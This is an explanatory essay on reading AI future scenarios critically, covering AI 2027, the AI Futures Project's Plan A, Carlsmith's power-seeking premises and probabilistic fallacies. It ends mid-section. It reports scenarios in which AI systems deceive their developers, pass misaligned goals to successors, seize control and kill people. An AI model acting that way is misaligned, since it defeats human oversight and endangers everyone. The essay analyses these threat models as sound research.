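# How to read AI scenarios critically when the published set is skewed

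## What AI scenarios are and how the published set can mislead

An AI scenario is a detailed account of one way the future of artificial intelligence could go, told as a sequence of events. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to the 1950s, when its early users applied it to military planning, public policy and business strategy. Governments, think tanks, technology companies and independent forecasters now write scenarios about AI, and a few have reached very large audiences. The best known, *AI 2027*, reached millions of readers, including US Vice President JD Vance, according to the introduction to the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

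Published AI scenarios reflect what writers chose to describe and what readers chose to share, and many possible futures were never written about. A reader who treats the collection as a random sample of possible futures can form wrong beliefs even if every scenario in it is careful work. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and dismiss a scenario because there are too many like it, but a skewed collection is not evidence against any single scenario in it.

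### Scenarios, forecasts and purposes

A forecast gives the probability that an event will happen by a certain date, such as a 10 percent chance that AI systems will do most AI research by the end of 2028. A scenario describes a sequence of events and need not include any probabilities. The sequence helps readers see how one development could lead to another, but it also makes it easy to forget how uncertain each step was.

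A premise is a claim that must be true for a scenario's later events to follow, for example that AI systems will soon be good enough to speed up AI research. A branch is one way the story could continue from an uncertain point. If a legislature could either pass a law or vote it down, each outcome starts a branch.

Authors write scenarios for at least four purposes. Some give their best guess at what will happen. Some describe a future as a warning, so that people will avoid it. Ten of the 59 computing papers that Barnett and colleagues reviewed used scenarios to anticipate threats, and one of the ten built "dark scenarios" about deceptive design in augmented reality. The Citrini memo, which moved markets in February 2026, also reads as a warning. Other authors explore several different futures without ranking them. Others write plans, which show how a future they want could come about. An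 older scheme from futures research sorts scenarios by the question they answer: what will happen, what can happen, or how can we reach a given target? Warnings fit this scheme badly, since someone writing a warning may think the future likely or merely possible.

Readers who mistake a set of scenarios for a list of the likeliest futures infer probabilities that the author never asserted. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five scenarios, excludes any estimate of their likelihood from its scope. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026), which presents four scenarios for the Canadian government, also disclaims prediction.

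### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, is a scenario intended as a best guess. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, wrote it with the blogger Scott Alexander, the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. They said that their goal was predictive accuracy and that the story was not a recommendation.

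Kokotajlo's team wrote the scenario one period at a time, from the stretch up to mid-2025 through to an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun, in a conversation she published in 2025 as *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, that the work took five people more than half a year full-time. When the team reached the strangest part of 2027, they stopped writing and played war games for ideas. In one game, somebody suggested that very capable AI systems could design lie detectors that really work. The players then found that rival governments could use them to check each other's word on a treaty, and that a president could test his own officials for loyalty, which in the game set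 off a coup and a countercoup. Nobody on the team had thought of this beforehand, and it is Kokotajlo's favourite evidence that writing a future out step by step teaches the writer something.

The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. They look impressive in demonstrations but bungle ordinary jobs. A fictional company called OpenBrain, with rivals three to nine months behind it, builds the largest data centres in the world and trains a model with 4 × 10^27 arithmetic operations, 200 times the story's figure for GPT-4. OpenBrain's systems then take over more and more of its research, so each generation helps build the next one faster. Meanwhile, the United States and China race each other, people begin to lose their jobs, and the models learn to deceive their developers. Late in 2027 the company must decide whether to continue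 with a system it has reason to distrust, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, it continues and humanity dies out. In the "slowdown" ending, the developers pull back and regain control of their systems, and people survive in a world where a few hold power that nobody can take back from them. The race ending came first, and the slowdown ending was added to offer a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

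Kokotajlo and colleagues were less confident than many readers assumed. In November 2025 they added a note to the site explaining that 2027 had been their mode, the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most economically valuable work). Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later even then, and they have revised their forecasts since. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI 2027* said that, with one possible exception, nobody associated with the project seemed to expect events to move as fast as they do in the story.

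Critics have called the work science fiction. In Sun's interview, Kokotajlo replies that most fiction sets out to entertain or to prove a point, whereas his team decided the events by asking what would really happen, and only then had Alexander rewrite the prose to make it engaging. He had seen the difference years earlier at a writing workshop held by AI Impacts, a small think tank that forecasts AI, where some participants wrote dated timelines and others described a day in the life of a character. Dates let readers see later whether a scenario was wrong, and they let two people with dated scenarios find the point where their expectations start to differ.

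That is a fair account of intention and effort, but a sincere guess can still be a bad one. The team also researched some parts more carefully than others. The project published detailed research on computing power and timelines, but for the 2028 American presidential election the team asked around, found that nobody knew, and wrote that Vance wins. Kokotajlo told Sun not to read much into it. The story presents the election result and the researched trends in the same confident present tense, so a reader can't tell which is which without the supplements. Kokotajlo also grants that this exact sequence of events is extremely unlikely, and calls it one path in a branching tree.

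### A plan by the same team

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second large scenario, *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, which it presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Alexander (2026) explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones (98.5 percent of them, by the team's estimate) and move them all to data centres that each side can inspect. The scenario makes America wise by what Alexander calls "narrative fiat", while every other country has to behave believably.

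*Plan A* includes the deal with China because its authors want it and think it plausible enough to aim for. A reader who comes away thinking such a deal is likely has mistaken a proposal for a forecast. A reader could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss the account of chip inspection as wishful thinking, though the authors worked hardest to make that part realistic.

### How a set becomes skewed

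A skewed set is a collection of scenarios in which some kinds of future appear more or less often than their probability warrants. The simplest cause is that nobody writes certain futures down. Kokotajlo told Sun that many people at AI companies expect something like *AI 2027* but are too busy building the technology to write about it, and that others stay silent to avoid mockery. Optimists, in his view, have written little in detail. He said that a blog post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, passed quickly over how anyone would make the AI safe, and that *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has no dates and assumes that problem solved. These are the impressions of one interested party, though a contest run by his group gives them some support. The group offered thousands of dollars in prizes for alternative scenarios and received about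 15 entries, most of which he thought weak.

Even that result was filtered, because the judges scored entries for plausibility. Kokotajlo recalled marking down one in which a superintelligence suddenly emerges from a normal world and another in which a speech by the Pope leads to global governance. Both may have deserved it, but judges with a view of the future will tend to find stories close to that view more plausible.

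More cautious work also leaves out branches. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND drafted largely by language models under the researchers' direction, acknowledges that a long stagnation in AI would substantially change the strategic picture, but states that it does not develop that case in detail. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *Plan A* pointed out that the American government never simply takes over the AI companies, despite strong political motives for doing so. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a broader complaint about scenarios of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence to AI bit by bit. It argues that these scenarios extend technical and economic trends while holding today's social attitudes fixed, and so leave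 out the points at which society might push back and change the course of events.

Futures that seem to be missing from the published set have often been described, but only briefly. *60+ Possible Futures*, an online brainstorm, includes futures in which people prevent AGI from ever being built, and its compiler offered to add any distinct suggestion they judged at least 0.01 percent likely. But a line in a list is much less compelling than a story told month by month. Slow futures have at least one full treatment, in *Advanced AI Possible Futures* from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. It has five scenarios with two endings each. In the scenario called "Plateau", AI runs into technical limits and settles into useful but narrow work.

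The evidence on whether people read "Plateau" is anecdotal. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, journalists say alarming pieces about AI are the ones that draw readers. The investor Ian Hogarth reported that his essay on "God-like AI" was the most read story on the *Financial Times* website the day it appeared. No one compared these pieces with hopeful ones of equal length and prominence.

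Shared authorship narrows the set in a way that is harder to notice. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* names six authors, four of whom had also written *AI 2027*, and Alexander contributed some of the text without taking credit as a co-author. He says *Plan A* starts from a timeline similar to the earlier one, already headed for an explosion in AI capability. *Plan A* and the two endings of *AI 2027* describe three very different outcomes, but they all start from nearly the same assumption about how fast AI would advance if nobody intervened, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence for it. Kokotajlo advises new writers to accept most of *AI 2027* and branch off where they disagree, which would produce more outcomes from the same starting point. Influence also crosses between organisations. CFG gathered informal feedback from existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. Such consultation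 may well improve a scenario, but it also makes agreement between CFG's work and *AI 2027* weaker evidence than agreement between projects that had no contact.

### What anyone has counted

Nobody appears to have counted published scenarios of advanced AI by how fast change happens or how it turns out. The closest work is a review by Barnett and colleagues, who searched a decade of computing papers and found 59 that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies, 21 of them mainly about AI. They sorted the papers by aim, and the most common aim, with 22 papers, was to gather the needs and values of the people affected. Many of the papers cover modest subjects such as voice assistants for older adults, and the review cannot show whether fast or catastrophic futures are over-represented among stories like *AI 2027*.

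In a smaller count, *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) finds that ten of 14 texts by AI executives combine belief in a nearly utopian future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) doesn't count scenarios, but argues that the dominant narratives on every side treat AI's course as fixed in advance and narrow policy debate to extremes.

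The claim of skew therefore rests mostly on informal observation. Counting scenarios would not settle it either, because skew is a mismatch between how often a kind of future appears and how probable it is, and people disagree about the probabilities. The Government Office for Science set illustrates the difficulty. For the original version, prepared in 2023, officials took five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gives 32 combinations. They discarded the implausible or incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. This is a sensible way to build a tool for testing policies, but nothing in it makes the share of scenarios with a given outcome match that outcome's probability. In the 2026 version, AI progress slows in two scenarios, continues in two and takes off in one, but this does not imply that a slowdown has a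 40 percent chance.

A set of scenarios can be skewed towards mild change as easily as towards drama. In "Slow Burn", the gentlest of the British scenarios, AI in 2030 outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks and disrupts less than expected. An official who planned only for that scenario would be relying on a slowdown, even though the same document reports that the length of software tasks AI models can complete about half the time grew from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The executives' texts lean towards enormous change that ends well, so a reader has to ask about pace and outcome separately.

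### Belief as a matter of degree

To correct for a skewed set of scenarios, readers need to be able to adjust their beliefs by small amounts, and probabilities let them do that. A probability here is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly a person expects something. Suppose a commuter thinks there is a 20 percent chance that tomorrow's train will be late. If her judgement is good, then over many mornings when she gives that number, the train will be late on about one in five. Now three colleagues tell her about their dreadful journeys last week, and she raises her estimate to 50 percent. She may be right to raise it, since the line may have a new fault. But colleagues with uneventful journeys had no story to tell, so she should ask how many of them there were before she settles on a number.

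Readers of AI scenarios can correct for the skew in the published set in three ways. They can treat each scenario as a claim about what follows if its premises hold, and judge those premises separately. They can look for alternative paths that nobody has written about. When a scenario has changed their beliefs, they can compare the change with how often similar things have happened before, with the estimates of expert panels and with quantitative models.

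## Reading a scenario as a claim that depends on its premises

A reader can rewrite a scenario as a conditional claim that a certain outcome follows if certain premises hold. This makes it easier to see which part they disagree with, which is hard to do when the scenario is told as a continuous story. For example, two readers may disagree with different parts of *AI 2027*. One may be sure that superhuman AI would upend the world economy but doubt that anyone will build it this decade. The other may expect it in three years but think the talk of upheaval is overblown.

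The easiest way to find a scenario's premises is to start from the outcome and ask whether it would still follow without each part of the story. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, AI systems kill almost everyone. The name of the fictional company, OpenBrain, doesn't affect that outcome, so it isn't a premise. The theft of an AI model is harder to classify. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, the scenario's co-author Eli Lifland recounts that China steals the weights of the leading American model (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) early in 2027 and so closes most of the gap. Later events depend on a close rival, but China could also have caught up through its own work. So the premise is that a rival is only months behind, and the theft is a detail.

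### What detail does to probability

P(A) is the probability of A, and P(B given A) is a conditional probability, the probability of B if A is true. Take the commuter whose train is late one morning in five. If a late train makes her miss her connection seven times in ten, the probability of both is 0.20 × 0.70, or 14 percent. If the missed connection then costs her the first meeting of the day half the time, the probability of the whole sorry morning is 7 percent. This calculation uses the chain rule:

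P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Each factor is at most 1, so adding an event to the chain lowers the product, or leaves it unchanged if the event was certain anyway. By the conjunction rule, P(A and B) is never greater than P(A). For example, every morning that the commuter is late and misses her connection is also a morning that she is late. Yet experiments on the conjunction fallacy have found that people often judge the more detailed account to be more probable.

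Lifland described the same trade-off from the writer's side. Vague statements are more likely to be true, but they give readers little to argue with, so the team made itself choose one specific set of goals for its fictional AI, though he recalled giving that choice a probability of only 10 or 20 percent. Choosing the most likely event at every step can also produce an unlikely story. Lifland gave the example of a 3 percent chance each month of something extraordinary. Any given month will most likely be ordinary, but if the months are independent, the chance of at least one extraordinary event in two years is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52 percent, so a story made up entirely of ordinary months would probably be wrong. Lifland thinks his team included too few strange events, although each one gives critics something to object to.

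Even a detailed account of an uneventful 2027 would have a tiny probability, so the tiny probability of the complete story in *AI 2027* is not a reason to criticize it. It is more useful to ask how probable its premises are and how probable its outcome is.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) already presents its argument as a list of premises with a probability for each. It examines the claim that by 2070 people will build AI systems that seek power and permanently take it from humanity. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, estimated each premise's probability assuming the earlier ones are true, as the chain rule requires.

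| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given those above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: people can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at powerful tasks such as science or strategy, make plans, and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
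| High-impact failures: some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this loss drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent and said he might add a point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. He gave only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises had changed, but small changes would have been enough. Raising the first five premises by 6 to 12 points each, to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 percent, doubles the product to 10.4 percent. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for every premise, the results ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. He also said that his central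 estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood.

When results are this unstable, the breakdown is more useful than the total because it shows where people disagree. The forecasting firm Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, to estimate the same premises. Carlsmith reported their median answers as of May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. They were higher than his on timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty, at 80, 90 and 58 percent. They were much lower on the other three, at 25 percent for high-impact failures, 5 percent for disempowerment and 40 percent for catastrophe. The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that safe AI would be hard to build, but they were far more confident that people would contain the damage, so convincing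 them that AI will arrive sooner would do little to reduce the disagreement.

Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the forecasters' view. He hadn't found their written arguments persuasive, and he thought that whether disempowerment counts as a catastrophe was largely an ethical question, on which he saw less reason to defer to them. A reader's own list of premises may include some of this kind, which evidence about AI progress won't settle.

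### How a long chain misleads

Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives about 0.2 percent, but their estimate for the whole chain was 1 percent. Some of the gap may arise because the product of a group's median answers need not equal the median of its members' products. Some may also come from the multiple-stage fallacy, a weakness of long chains that the survey also asked about.

Arbital's online reference entry *Multiple stage fallacy* uses a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as an example. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages and gave Trump at best an even chance of passing each, and 0.5^6 is about 1.6 percent. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets gave Trump a 75 percent chance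 of winning the nomination.

Silver may have been right that a Trump nomination was unlikely beforehand. But he probably erred in giving the later stages the same odds he would have given them in August, because if Trump won the early stages, Silver had misjudged the voters. Success at one stage made success at the next more likely, which is called positive dependence. Even people who know this rule find it hard to adjust their odds enough when they only imagine the earlier successes.

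Long chains can also make an outcome look less likely than it is. People avoid giving any stage a probability as high as 95 percent, so each extra stage lowers the total even when there is little real doubt about it. Ten stages at 80 percent each multiply to 11 percent, and a motivated sceptic can always add another. Some stages may prove unnecessary, as when Trump won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the last stage.

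In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry's promises, estimated the chance that the story in *AI 2027* comes true. He supposed that it needs eight developments, gave each a 5 percent chance, and treated them as independent for simplicity. The product, 0.05^8, is about four in a hundred billion, and he concluded that an asteroid is far more likely to hit him. But the developments are not independent. Each AI system helps to build the next, so an early success makes the later ones more probable. If one success guaranteed all the others, the same figures would give 5 percent, more than a billion times his answer. Neither full independence nor complete dependence is realistic, and Marcus offered his figures only as an illustration, but a result that depends so heavily on one convenient assumption is not evidence about the risk. He is right that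 the exact story has almost no chance of coming true, and its authors agree.

Estimating probabilities in stages is valid because the chain rule is a theorem, and the errors come from the numbers people put into it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, goes too far in thinking that nobody should estimate this way. Carlsmith discussed the problem before giving his own figures. He pointed out that bias in one method doesn't make another method better, and that stating an argument in few premises can hide how many separate things it requires. He also tried a version with only three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and got 4.6 percent. As he acknowledged, this was a weak test, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. A sensible precaution is to multiply the premises' probabilities, then estimate the outcome directly, and look for the reason if the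 two answers differ.

### Many paths to one outcome

A chain of premises follows a single path. To find the probability of an outcome, a reader has to add up every path that leads to it:

P(outcome) = P(path 1) × P(outcome given path 1) + P(path 2) × P(outcome given path 2) + …

The paths must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility, so the last one is usually "none of these". Suppose the question is whether a country will require a licence for the largest AI models. With invented figures, the sum might look like this:

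| Path | Probability of the path | Probability of licensing, given the path | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious accident alarms the public | 20% | 70% | 14% |
| No accident, but rivalry with another power makes the government want control | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Neither, but lawsuits lead companies to ask for clear rules | 15% | 40% | 6% |
| None of these | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Total | 100% | | 32% |

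Licensing has a 32 percent chance of happening, but the most likely story about it has a 14 percent chance, and adding names and dates would lower that chance.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a story of human extinction. In their online notes to the book, *One Extinction Scenario*, they say the story is not a prediction and accept that a few choices, each plausible by itself, soon make any particular path very unlikely. But they argue that an outcome can be more predictable than the path to it, because many paths lead to the same place. Lifland made a similar argument about the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which AI systems use a biological weapon. The weapon was simply the mechanism the team chose. He told AXRP that once people have let misaligned AI systems (systems whose goals conflict with human goals) run everything, the outcome is overdetermined.

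Lifland's claim assumes that people have already handed control to systems with the wrong goals. There may be many paths from there, but an outcome can't be more probable than a condition that every path to it requires. A reader who puts the chance of such a handover at 10 percent can't put the chance of extinction by this route any higher. The many-paths argument is a good answer to critics who object to the bioweapon, but it doesn't address doubts that AI will become so capable or that its goals will conflict with ours. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* also starts from roughly the same premises, and in it people survive.

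A detailed scenario that shows readers a plausible path they had never considered should still raise their probability for the outcome, even if the scenario itself is very unlikely. But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that adding up paths can also mislead. If a writer gives each of 12 separate paths a 4 percent chance when the right figure is 1 percent, the total comes to 48 percent instead of 12 percent.

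### The most likely year and the median year

A scenario's date is also a premise, and it is worth listing separately. Kokotajlo and colleagues clarified in a November 2025 note that 2027 was their mode for AGI, the most likely year, and not their median. The median falls later than the mode when much of the probability is spread over later years. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 18 percent in 2027, 14 percent in 2028 and 11 percent in 2029, with the other 49 percent spread over later years and never. Her mode is 2027, even though she thinks there is an 82 percent chance that AGI won't arrive that year. Her median is late 2029, when her probabilities first add up to half.

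Comparing an old mode with a newer median can make a change of mind look bigger than it was. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, lists news articles that compared the team's old mode with newer medians or model outputs. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when AI 2027 came out and December 2030 by January 2026. If "2028" means the middle of that year, as the group assumes, his median moved later by about two and a half years. Counting from the 2027 in the scenario's title gives three and a half. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to the start of 2035 over the same period. The group published a further update in April 2026.

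At the launch, Scott Alexander warned readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median date had slipped to 2028 during the project. The team kept the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander and others on the team expected slower progress, so he suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one in five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

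The claim that AI will automate its own development may be much more probable than the claim that it will do so in 2027. Marcus argued that if any of the breakthroughs came late, the whole timeline would be delayed. This is a strong objection to the dates but a weaker one to the outcome, because a late breakthrough could still have the same consequences.

### When "if" turns into "then"

Readers who accept a premise for the sake of argument can later forget that they did so. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes this mistake in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. A typical argument starts with a technology that might be possible and moves to a consequence that demands attention now, so that people end up treating a remote possibility as inevitable. In one of Nordmann's examples, if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the cure amounts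 to murder. Some advocates drop the condition and claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, without asking how likely the research is to succeed.

Nordmann did not object to conditional statements as such. He contrasted these arguments with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if current warming trends continue. People who heard that warning questioned the condition, asking whether the trends would continue and whether anything could stop them.

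A scenario written in the present tense makes it easy to forget that its premises are assumptions. By the time the AI systems in *AI 2027* take over, the reader has spent many pages in a world where those premises have already come true. A set of scenarios can add to the effect. Nordmann quotes a *Guardian* article that described routine brain implants and a life expectancy of 110 in some 30 years as the most conservative of a range of scenarios. He complains that the assessment was not based on consulting cognitive scientists or medical researchers, and that the prediction was supposed to be credible simply because people were making it. Similarly, a story in which AI takes over in 2032 can look cautious beside several in which it happens sooner.

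Nordmann also argued that ethical concern is scarce and that people shouldn't waste it on futures that aren't credible. But a small chance of a huge loss can be worth preparing for, which is why people buy fire insurance. To decide how much preparation is worthwhile, a reader still has to estimate the chance, and revisit that estimate as technology changes. One of Nordmann's examples of a speculative "if" was machines gaining ever greater agency, and AI agents can now complete software tasks that take people hours.

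Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) applied Nordmann's criticism to 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, and few papers that covered the infrastructure, politics and corporate power any such future would depend on. One paper they quote divides the short term from the long term at the moment when machines become self-conscious, though its author admits that people dispute whether machines can become conscious at all. Bareis and colleagues write as critics of this literature, and they left out the blogs and books where much of the debate takes place. They ran their search in September 2024, before *AI 2027* came out, so the review isn't evidence that *AI 2027* has the same faults.

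### Finding premises that nobody argued for

*AI 2027* opens with a prediction that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. Marcus complains that the scenario gives no argument for this, one of its central premises. It cites no productivity studies and offers no measure of impact, and in his view AI had so far changed the world less than mobile phones had. His complaint is fair, although the prediction could also be read as the story's conclusion placed at the beginning. Either way, a reader should ask what would have to be true for it to hold. For example, AI would have to transform physical production as well as office work. In a footnote, Marcus points out that the story assumes car factories can easily switch to making robots in large numbers. Much of the later plot depends on that assumption, though it is much less conspicuous than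 the opening prediction.

Sudden jumps in ability are another good place to look for unstated premises. The scenario has a series of AI systems, from Agent-1 to Agent-5, each far stronger than the last. Agent-2 improves by training on data produced by other copies of itself. Marcus replies that this works well in mathematics and coding, where answers can be checked, but that nobody knows how to do it for questions such as what a 30 percent tariff would do to the world economy. His objection shows that the scenario depends on skills carrying over from problems with checkable answers to problems without them. He also noticed that the story tends to change the subject when a technical explanation is due. For example, it turns to the president's briefing about Agent-3 just where a reader might expect to learn how Agent-3 works.

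Readers can test whether a scenario depends on a sentence by crossing it out and seeing how much of the later story would need rewriting. If most of it would, and the scenario gives no figure, source or mechanism for the sentence, it is an unargued premise unless a supplement supports it. Marcus calls the supplement on superhuman coding thoughtful, though he thinks it shows only that such coding could arrive in 2027. But the dates in a story don't always come from its supplements. Lifland said that the team did much of its work on computing power early and carried the results into the story. The forecasts of timelines and of the speed of later progress came afterwards, when moving the plot by a year would have been a lot of work, and they served mainly to explain the team's reasoning.

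An unargued premise may still be true, and critics have premises too. Marcus's case for longer timelines is based on broken promises, such as the driverless cars expected by 2017, so it assumes that AI will keep missing deadlines. He also thought it unlikely that reliable agents would truly advance AI research by the end of 2025. That date has passed, so readers can check what happened instead of relying on his guess.

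### *AI 2027* as one conditional sentence

Without its details, the race ending of *AI 2027* is a conditional claim. Its premises are that AI systems come close to automating all coding by early 2027, that they quickly become superintelligent with goals that conflict with ours, and that competition with China stops people from slowing down, so the systems pass on their goals and gain control of the economy. The conclusion is that, if all this happens, the systems will kill almost everyone by 2030.

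The sentence rests on at least seven premises. Each needs a probability on the assumption that the ones above it are true.

1. AI systems come close to automating all coding at a leading American company by early 2027.
2. This speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence follows in about a year, without a shortage of chips, data or time for experiments getting in the way.
3. The systems develop stable goals that conflict with human goals, and their developers see warning signs but don't fix the problem.
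4. A Chinese rival is only months behind, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes to continue despite the warning signs.
5. The systems design their own successors and manage to pass on their goals.
6. Companies and governments put the systems in charge of decisions, factories and robots, until people can no longer take back control.
7. Systems with that much power and those goals kill people instead of leaving them alive.

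The slowdown ending splits off when the committee votes to slow down. The company then uses its lead of a few months to make its AI safe. This ending depends on the additional premise that a few months are enough. Lifland said the team tried to write a good ending in which the safety work took longer, but couldn't find one with realistic international politics.

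## What a filtered set of scenarios can tell you, and how to find the missing ones

A reader who has given each premise of a scenario a probability still has to decide whether the scenario justifies changing those probabilities. The arguments and data in it can be much stronger evidence than the fact that somebody published it, which is usually weak evidence.

### What publication is evidence of

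Evidence supports a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable: it is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule uses this ratio to work out the new belief. The rule is simplest when written in odds, where odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

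odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader gives fast AI progress a 20 percent chance, or odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, and then reads a detailed story about it. She thinks there is a 95 percent chance that somebody would have published such a story by now if fast progress is coming, and a 90 percent chance if it isn't. The second figure is high because plenty of people expect fast progress and it makes a good story. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056. Multiplying her odds by this ratio raises them to 0.264, which is a probability of 0.264/1.264, or about 21 percent.

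She would have learned more if she had searched and found no such story. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.05/0.10, or 0.5, and her belief would fall from 20 percent to 11 percent. But a lack of stories is only informative about futures that people like to write about. Hardly anyone would write a long account of a disappointing decade for AI even if one were coming, so the shortage of such accounts is almost no evidence against such a decade.

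The blog post *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* compares the 2011 film *Contagion* with the pandemic of 2020. The film's virus kills 25 to 30 percent of the people it infects, within 48 hours. The post puts the real fatality rate for people under 70 between 0.005 and 1 percent, with death usually coming at least two weeks after exposure. *Contagion* took $136.5 million at the box office, and the post argues that a film with the real plot would probably not have earned as much. The post recommends a little more scepticism about a prediction if it could be the plot of a successful book or film, would mean living in interesting times, and is due in the next three or four decades.

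This is good advice about how much to trust a story's popularity. People are likely to publish and share a gripping story whether or not it is true, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1 but not below it. A gripping story is therefore no reason to think an event less likely than before. For example, in 2019, a prediction of a worldwide pandemic within a few years would have passed all three tests for science fiction.

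The contents of a scenario can have a much larger likelihood ratio. Suppose the story about fast progress includes a measurement the reader hadn't seen, and she judges that this result would be three times as likely if fast progress is coming than if it isn't. The measurement would raise her odds from 0.25 to 0.75, and her belief from 20 percent to 43 percent. If she already knew about it when she settled on 20 percent, reading it again should not change her estimate.

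She should also check what the measurement covers. The Government Office for Science uses data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on the length of software tasks that models can complete. It says these data are a useful signal of progress on structured work with checkable answers, but cautions that they don't directly measure messier work or how fast businesses adopt AI. A reader who expects progress in software to carry over to other work will give the data a higher likelihood ratio than one who doesn't.

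### Why ten scenarios can count for two or three

If ten stories about fast progress were independent, and each had a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, together they would multiply the reader's odds by about 1.7 and raise her belief from 20 percent to 30. Stories are independent here if, given whether fast progress is coming, the appearance of one doesn't make another more likely. Stories by writers who imitate each other aren't independent. If the ten stories come from three separate groups, and the later stories in each group just follow the first, her belief should rise only to about 23 percent.

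Double counting does more harm when the evidence is strong. If two scenarios cite the measurement with a likelihood ratio of 3 and the reader counts it twice, she ends up 69 percent sure of fast progress instead of 43. If ten scenarios cite it and she counts it every time, she ends up more than 99.9 percent sure based on one measurement.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has published enough about its methods for readers to trace such links. Its outside experts included Kokotajlo and Lifland, and an earlier story by Kokotajlo, *What 2026 looks like*, gave CFG ideas about which variables to track. CFG's researchers also belonged to an informal study group in which people from several organisations criticised each other's scenarios. The most direct link is in CFG's projections of the computing power used in the largest training runs, which use the forecast made for *AI 2027* and an analysis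 by the research group Epoch AI as their two upper bounds. The *AI 2027* forecast has computing power growing 3.4-fold a year, and CFG's scenarios start from rates between 2.5-fold and 3.5-fold. If that forecast is too high, CFG's faster scenarios are probably too high as well, so their agreement with *AI 2027* does little to confirm it.

Contact between projects can also make a set more varied. CFG at first assumed that an arms race over AI would lead to open conflict. Some of its reviewers thought a long, tense standoff was also plausible, and CFG wrote an ending for each outcome. So a reader shouldn't discount a scenario just because its acknowledgements contain familiar names. She should look at what the scenarios share, and count separate arguments and separate data instead of stories.

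### The dispute over selection effects

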